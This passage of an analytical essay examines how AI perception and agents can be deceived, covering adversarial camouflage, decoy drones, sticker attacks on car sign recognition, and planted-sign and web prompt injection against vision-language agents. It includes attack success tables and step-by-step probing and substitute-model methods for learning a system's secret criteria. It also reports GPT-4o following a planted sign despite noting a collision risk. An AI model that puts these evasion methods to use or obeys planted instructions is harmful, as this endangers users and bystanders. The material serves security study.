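An explanation of the machine's advice might help a soldier decide when to trust it, but opponents can attack explanations too. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The program still labelled the picture a truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck.

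### What a human reviewer can catch

Whether a person adds protection depends on the type of deception. People protect best against patterns designed to fool a model, such as the one on the printed turtle. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, viewers agreed with one another far more often than the targeted classifiers agreed with them. But those viewers saw the pictures themselves, and a reviewer who sees only the words "armed vehicle, 99 percent" has no chance to notice the mistake.

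Patterns that hide something are harder for a reviewer to catch. If a printed square stops a detector from registering a person, the detector raises no alarm, so the reviewer has nothing to approve or reject. To spot the person, the reviewer would have to watch the original video, and people are poor at watching a screen for hours when little happens.

A good decoy can fool a human reviewer too, though he might notice that it hasn't moved for a week. A copied radio code gives him nothing to look at, so he can catch the fake only by getting other evidence, such as calling the hospital or sending someone to inspect the vehicle.

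A simple calculation combines these differences with over-reliance. Let a be the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts the machine's mistaken advice without checking, and e the chance that the fake fools him when he does check. The chance that the fake gets past him is

a + (1 − a)e

The table uses invented values of e for a machine that has already been fooled.

| Deception | Fools a reviewer who checks | Gets past a reviewer who checks only 40 percent of cases |
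|---|---|---|
| Pattern that makes a bus look like a tank to the model | 2% | 61% |
| Good decoy | 50% | 80% |
| Copied radio code, with no other evidence | 100% | 100% |

Over-reliance does the most damage where people would otherwise be most useful. Better training in spotting patterns would hardly change the 61 percent, because nearly all of it comes from cases the reviewer never checks.

It also matters which decisions reach the reviewer. Sparrow points out that a weapon that needs permission only in some cases may still attack surrendering soldiers whom it has wrongly classified as fighting. If it needs permission for every attack, a person has a chance to spare them, but the weapon becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio link or the fighting moves too fast for a person to decide. Even if every attack needs permission, a truck full of explosives that passes as an ambulance never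 triggers a request to fire, so a soldier would also have to check the vehicles the sentry lets through.

Sparrow also considers restricting autonomous weapons to attacking only enemies who are firing. This would avoid attacks on soldiers who have surrendered, without the need for a reviewer. But enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came near, which would break no law.

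### The UN talks in late 2026

Countries have negotiated over human control of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a November 2024 draft included a ban on using such weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), also called for human judgement and control. But the campaign group Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the text set out duties without clearly banning weapons that lack such control.

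Human Rights Watch also objected to the removal of a sentence from an earlier draft. The sentence had asked states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Negotiators could have cited it to demand that the weapons resist interference, since a weapon that an opponent can redirect with a printed pattern is neither predictable nor reliable. Amoroso and colleagues had wanted a more direct rule, requiring states to do their best to protect such weapons from attacks on their AI.

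The UN Secretary-General had set 2026 as the deadline for agreeing on a binding treaty. In March, the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, said that countries would realistically miss it, according to ThePrint (2026). The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Turkey took a narrower view of what countries had accepted. According to a United Nations transcript, it said that the references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

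A conference in November was to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on negotiations to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the countries settled for more talks and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

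## Do these deceptions work outside the laboratory?

Whether better perception is enough depends partly on how often deception succeeds in the field. A cheap decoy that works every night is a serious problem, unlike a printed pattern that works only in simulation. The most convincing evidence would be a trial of a real product or weapon against the same targets with and without the disguise. Researchers have run such trials on cars, but the public evidence for weapons is mostly photographs, official counts and statements from people on one side of a war.

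### Zebra-striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks with white stripes over their dark green paint. Ukraine had stepped up its drone attacks on supply roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Its drones included the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, the Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object that AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it by itself.

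Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compares the stripes with the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range and course. The stripes on a truck are more likely meant to stop a model from recognising it at all. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the examples in the model's training data.

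Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine could retrain the model on thousands of images of striped trucks, but Russia could then change the paint and the cycle would start again. A second pattern, with leaf-like swirls instead of straight stripes, had appeared by 1 June, too soon after the first to show that retraining had defeated the stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but gave no details.

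Nobody has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks, and opinions conflict. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a Russian military blogger doubts that the paint will affect modern algorithms. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk also dismisses the paint, though his side would have reason to do so whether or not it worked.

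Videos of burning striped trucks would not settle the question either. Suppose 200 striped trucks and 800 plain ones are on the roads, and drones destroy 4 of the striped trucks and 48 of the plain ones. Ukraine could publish four genuine videos of striped trucks burning, even though those trucks were only a third as likely to be destroyed (2% against 6%). Even this comparison could mislead if the striped trucks used safer roads.

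Russia's use of the paint is also weak evidence that it works, because the paint is so cheap that a sensible commander might order it on a guess. If a loaded truck is worth $100,000 and painting stripes on it costs $200, the stripes pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of losing the truck by 0.2 percentage points.

Newdick thinks the paint is probably meant for the search stage of an attack, when software scans the road for possible targets. If the software misses a truck, the operator may never look at it. But an operator who does look will spot a striped truck far more easily than a green one. The paint may not affect thermal cameras, and engineers could teach a drone to look for stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, warns that a drone trained too aggressively on one pattern might also flag a logo on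 a civilian vehicle. This is a danger on roads that soldiers and civilians share.

The evidence for an earlier Russian trick is slightly better. In 2023, satellite images showed bombers with old tyres covering their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings made it difficult for many computer vision models to identify a plane. She was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to make Russia look good. But she was describing how models respond to pictures, and did not say that the tyres had made a missile miss a bomber.

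### RAND's trials with a drone and a Jeep

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked whether an enemy could use engineered patterns to hide a valuable vehicle from American surveillance. In their main field trial, they fixed printed patches to a Jeep and drove it through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models they were trying to fool, which gave the attacker the best possible chance.

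When the researchers added the patches to images digitally, the detection rate fell almost to zero. Printed patches had much less effect. They caused errors at low altitude, and at 100 feet the models detected the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. This seriously limits what can be concluded from the physical tests of vehicle camouflage described earlier, in which Lou and colleagues photographed a model car from the equivalent of 5 to 12 metres.

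A surveillance aircraft may be many kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at that distance, which is too large for a moving vehicle. They also calculate that if a patch worked 99 percent of the time, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This calculation treats each picture as an independent test, but successive pictures are almost identical, so a model that misreads one will probably misread the next.

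The trial used a real camera and a real vehicle, but not military software. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The range limit protects a distant aircraft more than a drone that hunts trucks from close by. Broad stripes should stay visible from further away than a detailed patch, so the trial doesn't show zebra paint is useless.

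Keeping the model secret made little difference in a separate digital test. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled 73 percent of small photographs correctly. An attacker with a full copy of the classifier cut its accuracy to 8 percent, and an attacker who had neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18 percent. They cautioned that both the model and the pictures were simple. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples.

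An enemy who can reach the deployer's computers may not need a pattern to deceive the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that, for such an intruder, an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera and show them to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind, but it remained unclear whether such attacks would work on other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024).

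The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also fool the cars. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limit signs; one read both. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They drove each car towards the sign three times at 5 mph in a rooftop car park, always on sunny afternoons.

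The car read the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when their inventors tested them on models the attacks were not designed for. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its inventors' test but failed on all four cars here.

The average understates what a careful opponent could do, because in both successes the stickers hid a stop sign from the same model of car. An opponent who bought or rented that model could find out which stickers worked and use only those. A few of the 28 failures may also have been partial successes, since there were few runs and a sticker that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight.

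Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the failure rate. They showed each car a sign for a second or more, hid it and waited. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after driving past the place where it had stood. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

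If an attack has a chance p of working at each of n independent moments, its overall chances are

hiding a real sign: pⁿ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of success at each of ten moments, they will hide a real sign throughout about one time in 1,000 but show a false one at least once about 999 times in 1,000. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier attacks, taking memory into account. Some attacks that had seemed to work 50 to 90 percent of the time now worked 6.6 percent of the time or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

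Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because the one car that the stickers fooled had this kind of memory and the one car without it resisted every attack. The cars' recognition models may differ enough from the public detectors that patterns that fool the detectors often fail on the cars.

These trials are the best evidence here on engineered patterns, because they tested finished products rather than models on a computer. They support the engineers who expect better perception to make hiding not worth the effort. But Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, and their mathematics implies that false signs are the greater danger.

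### Decoy drones

Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoys into Ukraine alongside its armed Shahed drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves and reflects them back to their source. The lens gives a light drone a radar echo close enough to a Shahed's for defenders to treat it as a threat.

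Maurin cites media reports that decoys make up half of the drones in an attack, although a Ukrinform report he links to gives a figure of about 40 percent. He says a decoy costs under $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A defender who fires one $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends fifty times as much as the attacker.

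Russia launched 433 drones, including Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas, on the night before 1 November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff counted more than 1,900 drones of these types in the week of 22 to 28 November and said its forces had stopped nearly 1,600, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026). If half of the drones were decoys and the defenders stopped decoys as often as other drones, about 800 of the drones they stopped were decoys.

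These totals don't show how often the decoys fooled anyone, because they count decoys and armed drones together. A defender may also shoot at a suspected decoy deliberately. Suppose an armed drone would do $500,000 of damage and an interceptor costs $2,500, about the price of Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone. Ignoring the danger to life, the defender should fire whenever the chance that the drone is armed exceeds 0.5 percent. At that price, shooting down a decoy may now cost less than building one, though it still uses up an interceptor and a crew's time.

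*Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that in early November, Ukrainian military intelligence described a new version of Russia's Gerbera decoy, the Gerbera-2, which has a 25-kilogram warhead. Even a defender who can reliably tell a Gerbera from a Shahed can no longer assume that the Gerbera is harmless.

Russia's continued use of decoys is better evidence than its use of striped paint, because thousands of useless drones would be an expensive mistake. But the evidence concerns air defences that include people, and doesn't show that decoys deceive a fully automated system. In January 2025, Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, made a fake radio call from the post, pretending to be in a trench that his side wasn't sure it still held. Within two minutes, a drone's thermal camera showed the Russians who had taken the trench coming out to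 check. Maurin presents this as a deception of people, and calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and his admission that nobody has demonstrated the effect is more credible because it runs against his commercial interest.

Maurin also hypothesizes that a decoy may work best when its signature is new, because the other side can train a classifier to label the fake correctly once it has confirmed examples. Even then, he hypothesizes, the decoy may waste some of an analyst's or a classifier's capacity.

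### Mannequins and dummy launchers

Russian forces have used simpler fakes on the ground. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that they were placing mannequins in trenches. The article raises the possibility of AI mistaking one for a soldier and wasting ammunition on it.

In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy rocket launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the weapon. The Russians leave a dummy where the operators will see it first and hide the real weapon nearby. In another case, they disguised a wrecked tank as the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood under better camouflage in a separate shelter.

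This tactic targets human operators, and the brigade had seen through both fakes by the time it described them. But we can't tell from reports like these how often such fakes succeed. A unit that destroys a dummy and never learns of its mistake will report a destroyed launcher, so the known cases are mostly failed deceptions. Published laboratory attacks are skewed the other way, toward successes.

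### Copied cues and engineered patterns

Overall, engineered patterns have done poorly in trials outside the laboratory. They work on particular models, at short range or in good light, and someone who wants to hide has to keep fooling the model. A copied cue, such as the Parodiya's radar echo, is less likely to fail because it doesn't depend on a flaw in one model.

In a RAND experiment, Zhang and colleagues simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on top of vehicles in radar images to hide the vehicles from a detector. The detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining it on images with reflectors brought that back up to 56, because the vehicle was still visible around the reflector. The bright spots would also have drawn attention to the vehicles. A decoy drone instead uses its reflector to produce the echo that the defender is looking for, so the defender needs some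 other cue to tell it from a Shahed.

Crude interference can also do better than an engineered attack. RAND tested ways to stop a program from identifying speakers of Mandarin Chinese. The program was correct 82 percent of the time on clean recordings. An engineered attack, which adds noise that listeners barely notice, reduced this to 70 percent, ordinary static to 56 percent, and a lower sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the engineered attack's inventors designed it to disrupt transcription, not to disguise the speaker. Zhang and colleagues note that a newer engineered attack fooled speaker-recognition systems 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air, though researchers usually test such attacks in quiet rooms with the speaker next to the microphone.

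The evidence is stronger for false satellite signals. In 2013, Humphreys and his students used fake GPS signals to steer a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with its owner's permission, and the ship's instruments raised no alarm. Airline crews flying near war zones have since reported that their navigation systems showed false positions. The fake signals work on many kinds of receiver because they copy a public format.

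The easiest deception may be to put a real cue in the wrong place. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars didn't move until someone removed the cones. Better cone recognition would not have helped, because the cones were real and a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet has good reason to stop.

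## Are agents that understand more harder to deceive?

The taxis in San Francisco detected the traffic cones on their bonnets but could not tell that they were a trick. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHAI* that researchers are connecting drones and cars to large language models partly to give them this kind of common sense, because no set of training examples covers every odd situation. A sentry with more understanding might notice that an ambulance is coming from an area with no fighting and no hospital, or that a tank has stood in a field for a week without leaving tracks.

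Understanding more also gives an opponent more to fake. Written text can't deceive a program that only recognises cones, but an agent that reads signs, emails and web pages may act on whatever an opponent has written there.

### Evidence and instructions in the same channel

A language model works on one long sequence of text. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, then the user's request, then anything the agent has looked up, such as a web page. A vision-language model also accepts pictures. One part of it, the vision encoder, converts a picture into the same kind of numbers that the model uses to represent words, and the model then processes both together. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, write this as

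A = f((p, u), v)

where p stands for the developer's instructions, u for the user's request, v for the picture from the camera and A for the resulting plan, which is a list of actions. Words on a road sign enter through v as pixels, and nothing in the pixels shows who put the sign there.

An opponent can plant text that an agent treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this form of spoofing prompt injection. A road sign's wording and position are cues that someone responsible for the road wants traffic to turn, and a planted sign displays the same cues without that person's authority. Anthropic points out that when an agent uses a browser, every page, document, advertisement and script could carry planted instructions.

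A planted sign can deceive a model that reads it correctly, whereas an adversarial patch exploits quirks in a model's weights and so may fail on a different model. Chang and colleagues saw the same limit with faint noise they designed on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL. The noise made that model follow misleading instructions in up to 94 percent of cases, but it worked on GPT-4o, a commercial model, in at most 1.3 percent. A written sign can work on any model that reads the language, and improving a model's reading won't protect it.

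The agent also can't just ignore signs. Chang and colleagues describe three signs that all read "TURN RIGHT". One directs traffic around a roadblock, another belongs to a car park, and an attacker put up the third to send the car over a cliff. An agent that ignores all three will hit the roadblock.

### Misleading signs on drones and robot vehicles

Burbano and colleagues tested planted signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, a small model with public weights. In one task, a drone had to make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded roof. In another, a driving agent had to choose what to do at a crossing. In a third, a police drone had to find a patrol car, and the attacker wrote the police department's name on an ordinary car. The researchers also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot vehicle that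 had an obstacle in front of it.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows are for pictures the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
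| Finding the patrol car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL2.5 when there was no sign, and far more when there was one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading. GPT-4o also followed signs in Chinese and Spanish. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two models that differ in many other ways.

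GPT-4o's explanations make the result more worrying because they show that it had the information it needed to reject the sign. In the robot test, it mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but gave more weight to the sign, which it took as evidence that it was safe to go forward.

The driving agent's common sense did protect it from some signs. When the researchers tried simple ones telling it to go, it still stopped for the pedestrians in front of it. They had to search for signs that worked, and they assumed that an attacker could test signs on the model beforehand and knew its standing instructions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often newer models would fail.

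### Camouflage against a driving model

Painted patterns can also mislead models that reason in language. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, designed a pattern to cover a whole car and tested it on Dolphins, a vision-language model adapted for driving. They made the model's internal representation of the painted car as different as possible from that of a plain car, so that the pattern would interfere with the model's answers to any question. Earlier camouflage usually targeted a particular output, such as the label "car".

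They trained the pattern on 6,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, with the camera 5 or 10 metres from the car, at three heights and in eight directions. The pattern caused errors in perception 28 percent of the time, in predicting what would happen next 56 percent of the time, and in planning what to do 78 percent of the time. The average was 54 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier camouflage and zero for a random pattern.

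The model's ability to reason did not correct the errors the attack caused in its vision, and planning was affected most. The attack mainly works for someone with full access to the model, and Kong and colleagues did not paint a real car. The success rate fell from 78 percent at 5 metres to 56 percent at 10 metres. In RAND's field trial, printed patches stopped working above about 30 metres, so a pattern like this may have a short range too.

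### Better reading without better judgement

Chang and colleagues separated reading from judgement to find out which protects an agent. They added short texts to pictures and gave seven models tasks such as editing a photograph or moving household objects. Some texts were helpful, such as a notice that a table's paint was still wet, while others were misleading, such as an order to throw away the credit card the robot was holding.

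Most of the models could read the texts well, but many ignored them when planning. The researchers then added a second model that only looked for instructions in the picture and passed them on. In a further version, another model judged whether to follow the user or the text. In the table of results for the four commercial models, the number before the slash is the share of helpful texts they followed, and the number after it is the share of misleading texts they followed.

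| Model | Alone | With a separate reader | With a reader and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 8.0% | 70.7% / 2.4% | 99.0% / 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% / 0.0% | 21.3% / 3.5% | 97.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% / 5.5% | 52.0% / 36.0% | 100.0% / 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% / 11.5% | 28.3% / 29.1% | 98.0% / 3.3% |

For three of the four models, drawing attention to the text made them follow more misleading instructions as well as more helpful ones. Gemini went from following 5.5 percent of misleading texts to following 36 percent. GPT-5 looked very safe on its own only because it ignored almost everything, including warnings it should have followed. Adding a judge made a large difference, and also worked fairly well for two of the three small open models. The third, DeepSeek-VL, still followed only 38 percent of the helpful texts.

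This supports the idea that understanding context makes an agent harder to deceive, at least when the deception looks odd. An order to throw away a credit card plainly conflicts with a request to put it on a shelf. A false notice that a working microwave is out of use would be harder to reject, because it looks exactly like a true one.

### Planted instructions in web pages and documents

Agents that work with text and software supply more evidence, because companies now measure how often planted instructions succeed. Early defences did poorly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against planted instructions and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attackers who adapted to the defences beat most of them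 more than 90 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues blame tests that rely on fixed lists of old attacks or on weak automated ones. The image defences that failed in 2018 and 2020 had a similar problem.

Models released since then have done much better in published tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of planted instructions in the company's own test, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that no attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark.

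Attack success rates depend on the test. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 only 2 percent of the time in Gray Swan's test, but the figure was 10 percent in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which plants attacks in long office tasks. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has a commercial reason to find attacks that succeed. The rates also depend on how the agent receives text. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. With safeguards, that chance was still 57.1 percent.

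Later models have therefore improved on the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they have not overturned its conclusion. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from contests held no later than April 2026, and OpenAI released Astra in September. The attackers could not adapt to Astra, so its 8.5 percent may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater understanding. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find planted instructions that work, then used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. This is adversarial training applied to text, and OpenAI continued it with Astra. OpenAI's own test also uses GPT-Red, so the 99.79 percent partly measures resistance to an attacker used in training.

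More capable models are not always harder to fool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that planted instructions succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, the most capable of three related models, and 2.94 percent against Luna, the least capable. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 31.4 percent of the time against Kimi K3 and 50 percent against its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The most resistant model in that test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was still fooled 2.4 percent of the time.

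Even a low success rate may not discourage someone who plants text, because each attempt costs little. At Astra's rate of 0.21 percent, a message that costs one cent to plant is profitable on average if a success is worth more than $4.76. An attacker with a truck bomb can't make up for failures by trying thousands of times.

### Copies that leave nothing out of place

Crude deceptions should become less useful as agents improve. In tests by Lou and colleagues, car camouflage did much less harm to two large, broadly trained models than to an older detector. The judge that Chang and colleagues added rejected nearly all orders that made no sense for the task. In both cases, the better system had more evidence to weigh against the false cue.

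A perfect copy provides no such evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why. For a vehicle approaching the sentry,

odds of an attacker after looking = odds before looking × P(observations | attacker) / P(observations | ambulance)

If one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, the odds that a given vehicle is hostile are 1 to 99 before the sentry looks at it. If an attacker copies everything the sentry can observe about a harmless vehicle, the sentry's observations are equally likely whether the vehicle is hostile or harmless, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. A more intelligent sentry with the same observations can do no better.

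Understanding can help an agent use more of the scene as evidence. Suppose the sentry learns to notice vehicles that sit low on their springs, as 60 percent of trucks full of explosives do but only 5 percent of ambulances. The odds that a low vehicle is carrying explosives become 12 to 99, or about 11 percent. That would justify stopping the vehicle for a search, but not firing on it. The attacker can respond with stiffer springs or a lighter load, so the new cue makes an ambulance harder to copy perfectly, but not impossible.

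Some faked cues match the real ones perfectly from the start. Tests of planted instructions measure whether text can divert an agent from what its user asked for, but a false fact can deceive an agent without diverting it. If a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice and a thief has replaced the account number, the agent can do exactly as asked and still pay the thief. Reading the invoice more carefully won't reveal the change if the false account number looks as plausible as the real one. The agent would have to check it against an earlier payment or call the supplier on a phone number it already had.

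## How quickly do opponents learn secret criteria?

A thief who has changed the account number on an invoice won't be ready for the agent to phone the supplier unless he knows it will. Once he knows, he may try to intercept the call. The value of keeping such a check secret depends on how long it stays secret and on whether the people who don't know about it are enemies or mostly honest people trying to qualify.

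### Watching whom the rule accepts

The safest way to learn a hidden rule is to watch the decisions it produces. An attacker with binoculars could note which vehicles pass the sentry and what they have in common. Loan applicants do much the same when they compare results with friends. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, a watcher's guesses become steadily more accurate as he sees more decisions, if he is considering the right type of rule.

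OpenSCHUFA, the German data-donation project mentioned earlier, shows how slow it can be to learn a secret formula by watching. Two campaign groups started the project in early 2018 to reconstruct the formula used by the credit agency SCHUFA. One of them, Open Knowledge Foundation (2018), reports that people sent SCHUFA about 30,000 requests for their own records but donated only about 3,000 of the replies. The replies came on paper, so donors had to photograph and upload them. The project had not collected email addresses, so it couldn't remind people to donate.

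Journalists analysed about 2,000 of the donated credit reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, and stressed that the donors were not representative. Older people, women and people who seldom moved house tended to have better scores. But the journalists could not tell how much each factor counted, or whether SCHUFA used it alone or with others.

The volunteers were also studying several rules at once. CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) describes four versions of the score since 1997, some of them outdated but still used by companies. In one case, two versions differed by up to 10 percent. When new European data protection rules took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA began sending people less information, which made further donations useless to the project.

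Ten months of observation therefore revealed the direction of some effects but not their weights. A borrower could learn that moving house might hurt his score without learning how many points he needed. Still, OpenSCHUFA is weak evidence that a determined opponent would be equally slow, because its volunteers could send in only the records they had.

SCHUFA argued in 2018 that revealing its formula would help people manipulate their scores, but in March 2026 it announced a score that people can calculate themselves. The new score is the sum of points for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. The old scores used about 100 criteria. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, notes that a separate mortgage score remains and that some large customers can get data drawn from 40 criteria. If borrowers game the twelve published criteria, lenders should eventually see more defaults at a given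 score than SCHUFA predicted.

### Probing

An opponent who can choose what to show the agent learns much faster than one who can only watch. Suppose soldiers search every vehicle above a secret weight limit, somewhere between 0 and 10 tonnes. If passing vehicles are spread evenly over that range, a watcher who knows their weights needs to see about 2,000 of them to find the limit to within about 10 kilograms. An opponent who sends his own vehicles can do it with ten. He sends one of 5 tonnes, then one of 2.5 or 7.5 depending on whether the first was searched, and halves the remaining range each time.

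Probing also works on markings. In the earlier example, the sentry checked three of ten plausible cues and held its fire if at least two matched. An attacker could send a remote-controlled vehicle showing all ten, then remove one cue before each later trip. If the vehicle still passes, he leaves that cue off. If the sentry fires, he puts the cue back on the next vehicle. After at most ten tests, he has found two cues that are enough to pass and lost only two vehicles.

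Each test risks alerting the soldiers, though, and the method fails if the sentry draws new cues at random for each vehicle.

### Building a substitute

An opponent can also train a substitute model to imitate the deployer's, develop a deception that fools the substitute, and hope that it fools the deployer's model too. The substitute lets the opponent make thousands of attempts in private.

An opponent may need only a few thousand queries to build a working copy of a model. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues made an exact copy of a credit-scoring model hosted by an online service, using 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. The service made this easier by reporting its confidence with each answer. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used 6,400 queries to train a substitute for a commercial classifier of handwritten digits. Pictures designed to fool the substitute also fooled the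 original 84 percent of the time.

Those models were simple by today's standards, and anyone could query them. A sentry that sees one vehicle every five minutes would take 22 days to answer 6,400 queries, and soldiers would probably notice if one person owned most of the vehicles.

Deceptions designed on a substitute model vary widely in how well they work on the real one. In RAND's digital test, an attacker without the model did almost as much damage as one with a full copy. But stickers designed on public detectors rarely fooled commercial cars, and faint noise designed on an open vision-language model hardly ever misled GPT-4o. A substitute is likely to work best when it resembles the original, so an army that adapts a public model or trains on public pictures makes it easier for opponents to build a close substitute.

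### Captured machines and changing rules

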